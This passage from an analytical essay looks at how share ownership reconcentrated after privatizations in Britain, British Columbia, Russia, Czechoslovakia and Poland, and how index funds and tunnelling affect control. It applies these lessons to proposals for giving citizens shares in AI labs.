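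ONS's *Ownership of UK quoted shares* (2026) reports that individuals held 11.6% of UK quoted shares at the end of 2024, the latest official figure. Overseas investors held a record 58.8%, up from 30.7% in 1998. ONS changed its methods in 1998 and again for 2010, so comparing nearby years may be misleading, but the fall from 54% to under 12% is too large to be an artefact of those changes. The figures exclude shares that people own through pensions and most funds, where somebody else normally votes. Direct ownership also became less common. Surveys cited by AMSR, an archive of British market research, found that 25% of the public owned shares in 2002 and 14% in 2022.

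If a large AI company followed the British pattern, most of the citizens' votes would move to professional investors within five to ten years, but no one person would necessarily gain control. Nobody took over BT or British Gas by buying out the small holders. Two smaller privatized companies were taken over, each within about six years of its first sale to the public. BP bought the oil producer Britoil, and Ford bought the carmaker Jaguar.

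### Free shares in British Columbia and the building societies

The closest precedent for Musk's gift dates from 1979, when the Canadian province of British Columbia offered every resident five free shares in the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation, which owned pulp mills, sawmills and part of a gas pipeline company. BCBusiness' *1970s* reports that the government valued the shares at $6 each, 87% of residents took them, and residents bought another $487 million worth. The price reached $9 in early 1980, fell below $3 in 1984, and never recovered. A share consolidation in 1995 wiped out the holders.

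The free shares were too few to control the company, and they had no votes. About 2 million people applied for them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The 'privatization' of a British Columbia corporation*, which makes 10 million free shares, compared with roughly 81 million that residents paid for. Residents received the free shares as bearer certificates, which belong to whoever holds the paper, and the province's law, Government of British Columbia's *Resource Investment Corporation* (1979), excluded bearer certificates from its definition of a voting share. When an opposition member proposed giving the free shares a vote, the minister called it administratively impractical, according to B.C. Hansard's *1979 Legislative Session* (1979).

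Many British Columbians never sold their free shares, and BCBusiness reports that certificates still lie in sock drawers around the province. A $30 gift was hardly worth a trip to a stockbroker. Musk's current promise is worth about $255 a child, and anyone with a phone can now sell that much stock in a minute, so inertia would do less to keep people from selling their shares in an AI company. British Columbians who kept their shares for years also had no influence.

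Britain's building societies, which are savings and mortgage lenders owned by their customers, made much larger gifts. Starting with Abbey National in 1989, several became listed banks and gave their members free shares in return for their ownership rights. When the Halifax converted in June 1997, 7.6 million members received an average of 330 shares worth £2,555, according to The Independent.

The Halifax let members sell without a fee during the first ten days of trading (explained beforehand in German, 1997, *What to do with windfalls*). That week, *The PEP gamble* in The Independent reported that more than five million people had decided not to sell for the moment. At most a third therefore sold immediately, about the same proportion as at British Gas, even though the shares had cost them nothing and selling was free.

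The Woolwich gave shares to about 2.5 million people a month later. Megginson and Boutchkova, using a database from June 1999, found 1.2 million shareholders, so the number had fallen by about half in two years. Barclays bought the Woolwich in 2000. Santander bought Abbey National in 2004, and the Halifax, after merging with Bank of Scotland, became part of Lloyds in 2009. The Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies* covers the others, including Bradford & Bingley, which the government nationalized in 2008. None of the converted societies is still an independent listed bank.

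Takeovers removed the societies' remaining small shareholders, including those who didn't want to sell, because a bidder who wins enough votes can force out the other owners. A hostile takeover of a leading lab is much less likely. Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion, which few buyers could raise, and its founders could refuse. A friendly merger is easier, especially when the same person controls both companies. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in 2026, for example, left xAI's outside shareholders with a minority of the votes in a larger company.

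### Russia's vouchers

Vouchers in Russia changed hands faster than shares did in Britain, partly because people needed the money more. From October 1992 any Russian could collect a voucher for 25 roubles, about five cents, and almost 97% of them had been distributed by the end of January 1993. Each had a face value of about $20 at the same exchange rate, but the market price stayed below $10 through the first half of 1993, according to *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993), a mostly favourable account by economists whose ideas had helped to shape the programme.

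The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* describes millions of Russians selling their vouchers at street-corner kiosks while inflation was high. Those who sold early did badly. According to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*, a voucher fetched more than $20 by November 1993, and in March 1994 the price briefly approached 50,000 roubles before falling to 20,000 on June 1. More than 42 million vouchers changed hands on the main exchange during the programme, some presumably more than once.

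But insiders would have controlled most Russian companies even if nobody had sold a voucher. Before each auction, the company's managers and workers chose a privatization plan, and in 77.8% of companies they chose the one that let them buy 51% of the shares, all with votes, for 1.7 times the July 1992 book value of the company's assets. After a year of very high inflation, that was a tiny price. The average company then auctioned only about 22% of its shares for vouchers, so ordinary citizens were competing for about a fifth of the votes.

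Two small surveys of 55 privatized companies in 1993 found that managers and workers together owned most of the stock, an average of 70% in one survey and 61% in the other. Managers had typically received 5% to 10% through the official schemes, but they already held 17% in the survey that counted them separately. They had bought more at auction and from their own workers, sometimes with money borrowed from the company.

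The managers controlled much more than their 17%. Many persuaded workers to support them informally, and others had workers sign over their votes through trust agreements. In several takeover fights, the managers kept their jobs only because the workers backed them.

Large outside investors also moved quickly. The truck maker ZIL, the largest company privatized by then, offered 30% of its shares for vouchers in April 1993. Seven large investors bought 28%, leaving 2% for everyone else, and all seven appeared to have business ties with each other. The auction itself therefore concentrated the outside votes, without any later resales.

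In Russia, reconcentration took less than a year. Control of a listed American lab seems unlikely to reconcentrate that fast, mainly because the shares are so expensive. The auction price implied that ZIL, with 103,000 employees, was worth about $16 million, whereas a tenth of Anthropic would cost about $150 billion. American law has also barred listed companies from making personal loans to their executives since 2002. But gathering workers' votes costs much less than buying their shares. The near-unanimous staff letter that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI suggests that lab employees might well sign over their votes to a founder they trusted.

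Russia's most notorious privatization deals came after the voucher program and involved shares the state still owned, so they don't show how quickly citizens sell. In the loans-for-shares scheme of 1995 and 1996, the government was short of cash and borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen. It pledged stakes in 12 companies as security, including the oil company Yukos and the nickel producer Norilsk Nickel. When the government failed to repay, the lenders auctioned the stakes, usually to themselves.

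Treisman accepts that the lenders rigged the auctions, but argues that the scheme was smaller than is commonly believed. The stakes came to 8% to 10% of the value of the Russian stock market, and he reckons that the old Soviet managers gained more than the new tycoons. That fits the 1993 surveys, which showed managers already taking control of ordinary companies two years before the first of these loans.

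### Where the holders stayed

BT kept more of its owners in its early months than British Gas did, and it gave them a reason to wait. According to EBSCO's *Great Britain Announces Plans to Privatize British Telecom*, anyone who kept the stock for three years got one free share for every ten, and buyers could also pay in instalments. The bonus was worth about 3% a year, a useful addition to a dividend but small compared with a quick profit of a third. It may therefore have helped to persuade undecided owners to keep their shares without changing the minds of those who wanted cash.

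A rising share price also seems to help keep citizens invested. Abbey National's shares began trading at 161 pence in 1989 and had reached 1,221 pence ten years later, and the bank still had just over 2 million shareholders in Megginson and Boutchkova's data. But a higher price also gives people a reason to sell. On average, buyers of shares in privatized companies beat the market over the following one to five years, British buyers especially, yet the number of shareholders in widely held companies still fell.

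The evidence that dividends discourage selling is weaker. British Gas paid them regularly and kept its remaining shareholders fairly well after 1987. But the electricity and water companies also paid steady dividends and lost more than half of their shareholdings within two years. Shareholders in an AI lab can't expect much of a dividend for years anyway, since the labs are spending heavily on chips and data centers.

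Footnotes to the Treasury's table suggest that fewer electricity shareholders kept their shares than the main figures show. The two English generators went from 1.67 million holders in March 1991 to 1.3 million in November 1992, and the Scottish electricity companies from 1.8 million to 1.4 million over a similar period, so both pairs appear to have kept 78% of their holders. But most applicants had to take shares in both companies of a pair, and the opening figure seems to count each applicant once, while the later figure may count the same person on both registers. If everyone who stayed had kept both stocks, the true proportion would be about 39%.

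The clearest cases of stable ownership are the offers with fewer than 100,000 buyers. Those buyers were probably already investors, had money to spare and chose the company deliberately. A gift of shares to everyone in the country would include people like them, but most recipients would not have asked for the stock, and such recipients have tended to sell.

### Selling to a founder and selling to an index fund

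Citizens' sales don't all have the same effect on control. Suppose every share in a lab has one vote, and citizens own 30%, the founder 30%, and other investors 40%. After eight or nine years, the citizens have sold half their stock, or 15% of the company.

If citizens sell half their shares and the founder buys all of them, he reaches 45% of the votes. Since many shareholders don't vote, that is usually enough to win without anyone else's support. If only 80% of shares are voted, for example, his 45% makes up 56% of the votes cast.

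If the stock goes to the open market, index funds will buy some of it. These funds own every company on a list such as the S&P 500, roughly in proportion to its size. Three managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) together hold about a fifth of a typical large American company. At that rate they would get about 3 of the 15 points, and thousands of other investors would get the other 12. The founder would stay at 30%. Control would be somewhat more concentrated than before, but the fund managers gaining it must also answer to their own customers, and an index fund can't buy another 10% in order to run the lab.

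The company itself might buy the shares. If it bought back the 15% and cancelled it, the founder's stake would rise from 30% to 35% without his spending anything, and the citizens would have under 18%.

A founder who wanted to buy citizens' shares would have trouble doing it cheaply or in secret. At SpaceX's price on November 25, 2026, 10% of the company costs about $170 billion, and American investors who pass 5% of a listed company's voting stock must disclose it within days. Gaining control this way would therefore probably take years, unless the founder was already close to a majority.

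The founders of today's labs mostly don't need to buy citizens' shares to keep control. Musk already has a majority at SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders keep their majority regardless of who owns the ordinary stock, so citizens could sell all their shares in either company without changing who runs it.

Who buys the shares would matter far more if Congress gave citizens enough votes to challenge a founder. Suppose it gave the new stock that Sanders's bill would create, half of every class, directly to individual citizens instead of a public fund. In a company with SpaceX's present share structure, Musk would have 41% of the votes and citizens 50%. He would need just over 9 more points for a majority, or about 18% of the citizens' votes. BT lost 19% of its first owners in about five months. If a similar proportion of citizens sold that early, Musk bought all their shares, and the shares kept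 their votes, he could regain his majority within half a year for at most about $155 billion.

Sales to index funds might have the same result, but more slowly. In most American companies with ten-vote shares, those shares become one-vote shares when sold to an outsider. Each such sale reduces the total number of votes, so a founder who keeps his ten-vote stock holds a larger fraction of them. On SpaceX's approximate share counts, Musk would regain his majority once citizens had sold about 45% of their stock, even if he bought none of it. That would take a little over seven years if they sold 8% a year. It would take about three and a half if they sold 30% in the first six months before continuing at that rate, which seems possible based on the British Gas register.

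## Investment funds that collect citizens' shares and votes

Citizens who let a fund hold their shares can lose their voting rights without selling them. In Czechoslovakia, most people who joined the voucher scheme gave their points to privatization funds before they owned any shares. The funds chose the companies and cast the votes.

### How the funds got the coupons

The Czechoslovak government wanted citizens to pick companies for themselves. Anyone over 18 could buy a book of 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, about $34 or a quarter of the average monthly wage (Laštovička, Marcinčin and Mejstřík, 1994, *Privatization and Opening the Capital Markets in the Czech and Slovak Republics*). The points had no cash value, but holders could bid them for shares in 1,491 Czech and Slovak companies or entrust them to a fund.

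Bidding ran over five rounds between May and December 1992. Officials set a price in points for each company's shares, then compared the bids with the number of shares on offer. *Performance of Czech Companies by Ownership Structure* (Weiss and Nikitin, 1998) describes the rule they followed. Suppose a company offered 100,000 shares at 50 points each. If people bid for 80,000, they all got their shares. If they bid for 120,000, everyone got somewhat less than they had asked for. If they bid for 130,000, more than 25% above the supply, nobody got any, and officials raised the price for another round.

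Few people could judge whether a cement works was worth 50 points a share, and by early January 1992 only 2 million had bought coupon books, against the 4 to 5 million the organizers expected. Then private funds began to advertise. The most prominent advertiser was Harvard Capital & Consulting, a new company with no connection to the university. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised that people who gave his funds their points could later sell their fund shares back for ten times the price of the coupon book. Other funds matched the offer. The investment arm of one large bank, Investiční banka, offered 11,000 crowns for a book's worth of its fund shares, and the bank offered a 15,000-crown loan as an alternative.

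The funds' promise to pay 10,000 crowns per voucher book cost them less than it seemed to. When they made it, organizers expected so few participants that each voucher book would buy company assets with a book value of nearly 70,000 crowns. In the end 8.56 million people took part, nearly three-quarters of those eligible, and the figure fell to about 32,000 crowns. A fund could still keep its promise if it sold its shares for a third of their book value. But most citizens had no idea what their points would buy, and a sure profit of 9,000 crowns, more than two months' wages, looked far better to them than the risk of choosing shares themselves.

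In Czechoslovakia's first wave of privatization, 5.8 million people gave all of their points to a fund before the bidding opened, and another 420,000 gave funds some of theirs. The funds collected about 72% of the points. In *Ownership Concentration and Restructuring in Czech Manufacturing Sector*, Vychodil (2001) counted 264 funds in the Czech lands and 165 in Slovakia. Setting one up took 100,000 crowns of capital, about $3,600, and a licence that the finance ministry granted almost automatically. Most of the funds were tiny, but five founders, each running one or more funds, collected 38% of all the points citizens had bought.

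| Founder of the funds | Kind of business | Share of all first-wave points |
|---|---|---|
| Česká spořitelna | Czech savings bank | 11.1% |
| Investiční banka | Czech bank | 8.5% |
| Harvard Capital & Consulting | Independent firm | 7.5% |
| Všeobecná úverová banka | Slovak bank | 5.8% |
| Komerční banka | Czech bank | 5.4% |

More than 800,000 people trusted Harvard with their points. A second wave in 1993 and 1994 added more companies and funds but left the same kind of owner in charge. By the spring of 1996, Kožený controlled about 15% of the Prague stock exchange, and some 15 funds owned two-thirds of the shares listed there, according to *Governance Czech-Up*, an article in IR Impact, a magazine for investor-relations staff.

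In Britain, ownership took years to become concentrated again, as small shareholders sold to pension funds and foreign investors. In Czechoslovakia, this happened before the shares existed, because most of the new shareholders owned shares in funds rather than in the companies themselves.

### The limit on a fund's stake

Ministers welcomed the funds because they worried that scattered owners would leave the old factory managers in charge. They then worried that the funds would be too strong. In January 1992, as Harvard's campaign drew crowds, the government barred any one fund from owning more than 20% of a company. Funds with the same founder could together own up to 40%, a limit that officials later cut to 20%.

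An investor with 20% of a company's shares can have far more than 20% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. Laštovička and colleagues give the example of a company in which three investors own 10%, 10% and 20%, and thousands of citizens own the other 60% but never attend. The investor with 20% then casts half of the votes. The researchers applied this calculation to 949 privatized companies and found that in 754 of them, the five largest funds together could outvote every other large investor. Small shareholders did stay away from meetings, so the calculation fairly described who had control.

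Fund managers also found ways around the limit. Some merged their funds, as Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar (2004) note in *Ownership, Control and Corporate Performance After Large-Scale Privatization*. Others worked with a partner that the limit didn't cover, as Harvard did with Stratton Investments, the vehicle of the American financier Michael Dingman. By early 1996 Harvard's own stake in the chemical company Fatra had reached 52%.

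Parliament tightened the rules that year, but they did not take effect immediately, and many funds used the delay to turn themselves into ordinary holding companies, which pay more tax but have no limit on their stakes. Vychodil found that most of the independent funds did this, while most of the banks' funds did not. In some cases the managers controlled enough of a fund's votes to push the change through. Citizens who had handed over their coupons for a diversified investment now owned part of an industrial group that they had not chosen and could not easily leave.

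### Who governs the governors?

The Czech state hadn't given up all control either. It kept 40% of Česká spořitelna, 45% of Investiční banka and 44% of Komerční banka. Together, the three banks' funds had collected a quarter of all the points. Politicians meant to sell these stakes to foreign buyers, but the sales didn't start until 1998. The law barred funds "established by banks" from buying bank shares, but the banks had established their funds through subsidiaries, so the ban didn't apply. Some funds bought shares in their own parent bank.

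Banks wanted seats on company boards partly so they could sell the companies loans and other services, not only to raise share prices. A 10% stake was usually enough to get a seat. This is partly why the big banks' funds each bought into hundreds of companies, while Harvard concentrated on 51. Weiss and Nikitin point out that a bank might earn more by staying on good terms with a company's managers than by having its fund remove them.

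Reformers wanted investment funds in voucher privatization because millions of small owners can't supervise managers. David Ellerman, then an economist at the World Bank, thought the funds had the same problem. They also had millions of small owners, and the people who ran them were not owners but employees of separate management companies working under contract. In *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds*, Ellerman asked "Who governs the governors?" and found that the advisers who had designed these schemes had said remarkably little about it.

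In Ellerman's example, a fund owns 30% of a company and pays its management company a yearly fee of 3% of the fund's assets. If the managers raise the company's value by $100, the fund gains $30 and the managers get 90 cents. Czech law capped the fee at 2% of assets or 20% of profits, and nearly all managers chose the 2%. With a 20% stake, the same $100 brought them 40 cents. Ellerman counts only one year's fee, and an improvement that lasted ten years would bring in ten times as much, but even $4 on $100 is a weak reason to spend years turning round a steelworks. A manager could earn much more through side deals that drained the fund or the companies it owned.

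Shareholders in a badly run fund had almost no way to remove its managers. They couldn't take their money out, because these were closed-end funds, whose shares an investor can only sell to somebody else. Some traded at 80% below the value of the shares they held. A raider would normally buy up such a fund, dismiss the managers and sell the assets, but many management contracts ran for six to ten years and could not be cancelled. Voting on behalf of absent holders also required a notary. One large shareholder, Czech Value Trust, removed the managers of a fund called Trend, but almost nothing was left in it by the time the new managers took over. Weiss and Nikitin knew of no later attempt at a hostile removal.

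Managers who had run funds since the first wave had one good reason to perform well in 1993, which was to attract coupons in the second wave. That incentive ended after the second wave because there were no more coupons to attract.

### Did companies do better with a large owner?

None of this proves that the funds harmed the companies they owned. A fund with weak incentives may still watch a factory manager more closely than 50,000 citizens who never come to a meeting. Other World Bank economists thought the Czech funds had done that.

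*Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance in the Czech Republic* (Fitzsimmons, 2002) reviews the Czech funds' record. Claessens, Djankov and Pohl compared about 700 listed Czech companies between 1992 and 1995 and found higher profits and share prices where bank-run funds had large stakes. Results were best where a company's main lender also held a large stake through its fund. A later synthesis of 23 studies across the former communist countries scored each type of owner on how much it improved companies, with foreign investors set at 100. Funds not tied to banks scored 98, and banks 53. Fitzsimmons concluded that the funds had helped, possibly because banks could get scarce loans to the companies they part-owned, and because the realistic alternatives were the old managers, the workers or the state.

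Claessens and Djankov (1999), in *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic*, examined whether companies do better with a few large owners, whoever those owners are. In 706 companies from 1992 to 1997, more concentrated ownership was associated with higher profits and higher output per worker. The association held only weakly once they accounted for the type of owner, or for the possibility that large owners had picked the better companies.

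The main weakness of this evidence is that the funds may have chosen companies that were already more profitable. The funds had analysts, while most citizens were guessing. Figures from Laštovička and colleagues suggest that the funds sought the companies in highest demand. The funds used 6.1 billion points to get 176 million shares, or about 35 points a share, while individuals used 2.5 billion points to get 102 million shares, or about 24 points a share. If a fund buys into a company with a 15% profit margin and the margin stays at 15%, a comparison of profit levels would count that margin in the fund's favor, even though the fund did nothing to improve the company.

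Weiss and Nikitin therefore related each company's ownership to later changes in its profits, output per worker and output per unit of capital, instead of to their levels. Concentrated ownership improved performance only when the large owners were not privatization funds. However, they had to cut their sample from about 750 companies to 125, and the share in which a fund was the largest owner fell from 48% to 30%. The excluded companies may have been the ones where funds mattered most.

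Studies of the years after 1995 are less encouraging about large owners in general. Kočenda (2003), in *Performance of czech voucher-privatized firms*, found no link between concentrated ownership and better performance from 1996 to 1999, and only a limited effect from foreign owners. Hanousek and colleagues covered nearly every medium and large Czech company in the scheme over the same four years. They also measured changes, and they used data on each company from before privatization to separate the owner's effect from the owner's choice of company. Large foreign owners improved some measures, chiefly sales growth. Large domestic owners didn't raise profits, which the researchers considered consistent with looting.

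The studies probably disagree partly because they cover different years. In 1995 and 1996 investors swapped huge blocks of shares privately, often without telling anyone, so ownership records from those years are unreliable. Studies that start earlier also include the months just after privatization, when owners had little time to change anything. Results from 1996 onwards reflect more settled ownership, and Hanousek and colleagues have the most complete sample. Fitzsimmons wrote before their study came out. On the evidence now available, having a large owner did not guarantee a better company, and who the owner was mattered a great deal.

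### What a block holder can do that a crowd cannot

An investor with a large block of shares can at least force changes at a company. In November 1995 Harvard and Stratton together sought control of Sepap, a paper maker worth about $300 million, of which the Swedish company AssiDomän already owned 34%. They won 57% of the vote, filled the board with their own people and removed the top five executives. Nothing similar happened at privatized companies elsewhere that had hundreds of thousands of small owners. If a frontier lab refused to let outside testers in, its owners would have to do roughly what Harvard and Stratton did, which would be much easier for two large holders than for two million small ones.

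However, the citizens whose coupons had bought Harvard's stake had no part in the decision on Sepap. Harvard used their votes to help an ally, and IR Impact reported complaints that Harvard was selling good assets to pay for such fights. Its largest fund lost more than 2% over a period in which the Prague market rose 19%, although Harvard said that this figure left out the shares it had sold to Dingman. A Czech court later convicted Kožený of fraud involving the group's assets.

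Another limitation is that the studies measured profits, sales and output per worker, not safety. A "good" owner in them is one who gets managers to improve those results, and at a lab such an owner might well press for an earlier release. The Czech evidence therefore supports only the narrower point that a large shareholder can overrule management. How shareholders use that power depends on what they want and whom they answer to.

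The funds didn't keep their power for long either. *Firm Ownership Structures* (Kočenda and Valachy, 2002) follows 645 voucher-privatized companies from 1996 to 1999. The largest owner's average stake rose from 38.9% to 51.8%, and the average combined stake of the five largest rose from 57.4% to 69.2%. In 317 companies no owner had more than 35% in 1996, and by 1999 this was true of only 151. An investment fund was the largest owner of 145 companies in 1996. By 1999 an industrial company was the largest owner of 57% of these, and a fund was still the largest owner of only 31%. A few of the new industrial owners may have been the old funds under a new legal form.

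So the average company went from ownership by a public of millions to having a majority owner within about seven years of the first auction. Owners with very large stakes usually kept them. Of the companies whose largest owner held more than 63% in 1996, 79% still had an owner with a stake that large in 1999. These figures show little sign of ownership spreading out again.

### Poland's state-designed funds

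Poland tried to avoid the Czech problems by creating the funds itself. In 1995 the government set up 15 National Investment Funds and gave them most of the shares in 512 companies. Each company had one lead fund, which got 33% of its shares. The other 14 funds split another 27%, the employees got up to 15%, and the state kept the rest. From late 1995 each adult could pay 20 zlotys, about $8, for a certificate that could be exchanged for one share in every fund, so citizens didn't choose a company or a fund. About 26 million people bought one. Because there were no coupons, no private fund could collect them as Harvard Capital had.

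The design gave each company's lead fund a clear duty to look after it, since the lead fund held 33% and had far more to gain than the other funds, which held about 2% each. It also paid managers for results. According to Weiss and Nikitin, managers were to get 15% of the fund's assets after ten years, on top of a yearly percentage of assets. By Ellerman's arithmetic, a manager who raised a company's value by $100 would add $33 to the lead fund and about $5 to that final payment, more than five times the 90 cents in his example.

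Ellerman still judged that the funds had not met expectations. The government had recruited Western experts to run them, but each fund was the lead owner of about 34 companies, far too many to rebuild at once. Most of its managers were financiers who had never worked in industry, and better pay did not solve these problems.

The design did not keep ownership spread out either. The certificates could be traded from the start, and at their peak they sold for more than 100 zlotys, over five times what they had cost. Most Poles sold, for the same reasons Britons sold their British Gas shares. Banks and investment firms bought the certificates and then the fund shares, and within a few years they had controlling blocks in most of the funds. Some of these investors replaced the managers the state had picked. Parliament repealed the law behind the programme in 2012, and by then the funds were ordinary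 listed companies.

Poland's funds took longer to fall under private control than the Czech ones, mainly because the state initially chose who ran them. But the state let people trade the certificates freely, so anyone who bought enough of them could take over a fund and its 33% stakes in dozens of companies.

### Index managers today

Americans who invest through index funds have made a similar bargain, because the fund's manager normally votes the fund's shares. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together typically hold a fifth of a large company's shares, which gives them a quarter of the votes cast if investors vote 80% of the shares. That is much less than the Czech funds had, and American law makes it far harder for a manager to strip a fund of its assets. Investors can also sell on any working day at the full value of their holdings, which Czech fund holders could not do.

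Ellerman's incentive problem is worse here, though. If a manager held 8% of a company for customers who pay a 0.03% annual fee, and its efforts raised the company's value by $10 billion, the customers would gain $800 million and the manager would earn an extra $240,000 a year. An index manager therefore has little reason to study one company's safety tests. It would also lose very little if a lab delayed a model, so it has hardly any financial reason to oppose caution either.

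A better argument for expecting index managers to care about safety is that an index fund owns shares in nearly every large company. If a lab's model helped criminals break into banks and hospitals, the fund would also bear losses at its other companies, while someone who owned shares only in the lab would not. On this reasoning, an index fund should want the lab to be more careful than the lab's founders do.

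BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have each declined to back most shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters. BlackRock backed about 4% of them in the year to June 2024 and less than 2% the following year. Vanguard's funds considered 400 such proposals at American companies in the first half of 2024, a period that included the requests for AI reports at Meta and Alphabet, and backed none. State Street backed more than the other two but still voted against most. Managers usually explain that a proposal is too prescriptive or that the company already publishes enough, and some of the proposals are poor. But these managers can decide close votes. A request for a report on AI training data at Microsoft got about 36% in December 2024. If all three managers were among its opponents, their support would have carried it.

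It has become riskier for index fund managers to press companies for changes. Investors with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form if they don't try to influence control. In February 2025, SEC staff warned that investors may lose this right if they press a company to adopt a policy and tie their votes on directors to its response. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the warning. Telling a lab's directors to admit outside testers or lose their seats would be oversight in the sense used here, but it would also be very close to the conduct SEC staff described. An index manager can still vote against the directors, but it has to be careful about telling them why beforehand.

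The labs' share structures reduce the index managers' influence further. At Meta, where Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, a fifth of everyone else's shares carries roughly 8% of the total vote. If the three managers ended up with a fifth of Anthropic's Class A stock, they would have about 10% of the vote for three of its seven directors.

Children's accounts will add to the index managers' votes. Apart from donated stock such as Musk's SpaceX shares, a Trump Account can hold only funds that track an index of mostly American companies and charge no more than 0.1% a year. This legal restriction is sensible investment advice, but the fund's manager decides how to vote the children's shares unless the fund offers pass-through voting, which lets investors direct their portion of the votes. Cannon's Innovation Accounts for adults would work the same way.

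The amounts are small for now. If 70 million accounts each held $1,000, they would own about 0.1% of the American stock market, and the funds' managers would cast an additional 0.1% or so of the votes at each company. At $50,000 an account, which a family could reach by saving steadily until the child grew up, the share would be about 5%. When the lock on Musk's shares ends, a family that sells them before the child turns 18 would probably have to put the money into one of these funds. The family would then give up its direct vote at SpaceX and own a small part of a fund whose manager casts the votes.

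Parents who disliked how a manager voted on AI could move the account to another manager. Most would be choosing among BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and a few smaller firms that sell nearly identical funds, and they would have to care enough about a vote at one company to look up how each firm had voted.

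## How insiders can drain a company with many small owners

A citizen can keep her shares, vote at every meeting and still end up owning part of an empty company. Suppose the managers of a steelworks sell its best mill to a firm of their own for a tenth of its value. She still owns the same percentage of the steelworks, but the mill's profits now go to the managers. Czechs called this tunnelling. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) uses the word for any transfer of assets or profits out of a company for the benefit of the people who control it. This definition excludes incompetence, bad investments and jobs for relatives, although those cost shareholders money too.

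### Taking the assets or taking the shares

Some controllers trade with the company on terms that favor themselves. They buy its property cheaply, sell it supplies at inflated prices, make it guarantee their debts, or take business opportunities that belonged to it. In a French case, the Peronnet family controlled a company in which an outside firm held a minority stake. The family set up a second company that it owned outright, which borrowed money, built a warehouse and rented it to the first. The rent repaid the loan, leaving the family with a warehouse that the first company might have built for itself. The outside firm sued and lost. The court noted that the first company's sales had grown, but did not consider whether the rent was fair.

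Insiders can drain a company through prices as well as rent. Sarcem, a Swiss company, owned 51% of Marcilli, an Italian machinery maker, and two individuals owned the other 49%. The two complained that Sarcem forced Marcilli to export only through Sarcem, marked the machines up too much, sold them under its own name and paid late. An Italian court declined to appoint an investigator because Sarcem's conduct could be part of a policy for the whole group of companies.

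Other controllers leave the assets alone and dilute the small owners by issuing themselves new shares at a low price. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has 100 million shares, of which the controller owns 51 million and citizens own 49 million. The controller uses his majority to issue himself another 100 million shares at 10 cents each. The company now has $10 million more in cash but twice as many shares, so each is worth 55 cents instead of a dollar. The citizens' holding falls from $49 million to about $27 million, and their share of the votes from 49% to 24.5%.

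In a squeeze-out, the controlling shareholder buys the small owners' shares for less than they are worth. Volkswagen, which owned 75% of Audi, paid one small Audi shareholder 145 marks a share, based on its own valuation. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14% stake. The German Supreme Court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint because, it held, Volkswagen owed him no duty of loyalty.

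Johnson and his co-authors were worried because the judges in these cases were applying existing law. Courts in much of continental Europe accepted a deal if it had a plausible business purpose and broke no specific statute. American and British judges start from a broad duty of loyalty and ask whether the deal was fair to the other owners. They would have expected the Peronnets to produce an independent valuation of the rent or the approval of independent directors. The business judgment rule would probably protect a lab's directors if they released a risky model, but it doesn't protect a deal from which they personally profit.

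### How much a controller will take

Economists describe the temptation with a short calculation. Suppose a controller has a right to a fraction *a* of a company's profit and diverts a fraction *s* of that profit to himself. He keeps everything he diverts, but he also loses his own portion of it as a shareholder. He must pay to hide the diversion and defend it as well, at a cost of *ks*²/2. For each dollar of profit he therefore ends up with

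*a*(1 − *s*) + *s* − *ks*²/2.

Diverting one more cent brings him 1 − *a* cents and costs him *ks* cents. He stops when the two are equal, at *s* = (1 − *a*)/*k*.

The constant *k* covers everything that makes diversion costly, including the shell companies and lawyers, the chance that an auditor or journalist notices, the chance that a shareholder can obtain the documents and win in court, and the size of the penalty. The cost rises with the square of *s* because an absurdly generous contract is much harder to explain than a slightly generous one. The table gives the fraction of profit that a controller would divert at different values.

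| Controller's right to profit | Weak courts (*k* = 1) | Middling courts (*k* = 5) | Strict courts (*k* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% | 1.9% |

At a company that earns $1 billion with *k* = 5, a controller with half of the profit rights would take $100 million, which would cost the other owners $50 million. A controller with only 5% of the profit rights would take $190 million and cost the others about $180 million. Strict courts would cut these amounts by 90%.

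Share classes increase the temptation to divert money because they let a founder control a company while owning little of its profit. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of its stock. If they give away 80% of that, as they have pledged, they will have a right to about 2% of the profit but keep the same votes. With *k* = 5, the formula's estimate of diversion would rise from 18% to 19.6% of profit. But the model assumes that controllers care only about money, which is implausible for people giving away most of their fortunes. The founders would also have to get a deal past the four directors whom the trustees choose.

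In the same model, public ownership can increase a founder's incentive to divert profit. If a law gave half of a company's stock to the public and a founder's right to profit fell from 40% to 20%, he would want to divert 16% of profit instead of 12%, provided he still had control. The public's representatives on the board would have to make diversion about a third more costly (*k* of 6.7 instead of 5) to keep it at 12%. Directors who can read the contracts might well manage that, but millions of separate shareholders would find it much harder.

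### How common was it in the Czech Republic?

Czech insiders faced a low *k* because the country had no independent securities regulator until 1998, investors often traded large blocks of shares in private, and many of the transfers that ruined small shareholders were legal.

Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2001), in *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, found that some insiders stripped a company's assets and also looted it, which meant having it borrow heavily with no intention of repaying and using the loans for private purposes. A manager who strips a factory worth 100 million crowns can take at most 100 million. If a friendly bank lends the factory another 200 million, he can take that too and leave the bank unpaid. The larger privatized companies had privileged access to loans from banks that the state still controlled, and those banks had little incentive to collect. Some of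 the loss therefore fell on taxpayers, who were often small shareholders too.

This research covers 1993 to 1996, when Czech ownership was still changing. It attributes the draining of companies to failures by banks and regulators as well as to scattered share ownership, a useful finding for anyone designing a new scheme. An American lab's lenders are mostly private and want their money back.

Most Czechs came to believe that all the privatization funds had been tunnelled. Šuterová (2020), in *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation*, tested that belief with the daily share prices of 149 funds from October 1993 to the end of 1999. Inquiries eventually found fraud at 27 of them. She compared each fund with the index of all shares on the Prague exchange, using the standard equation

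fund's return − safe interest rate = α + β × (index's return − safe interest rate) + error.

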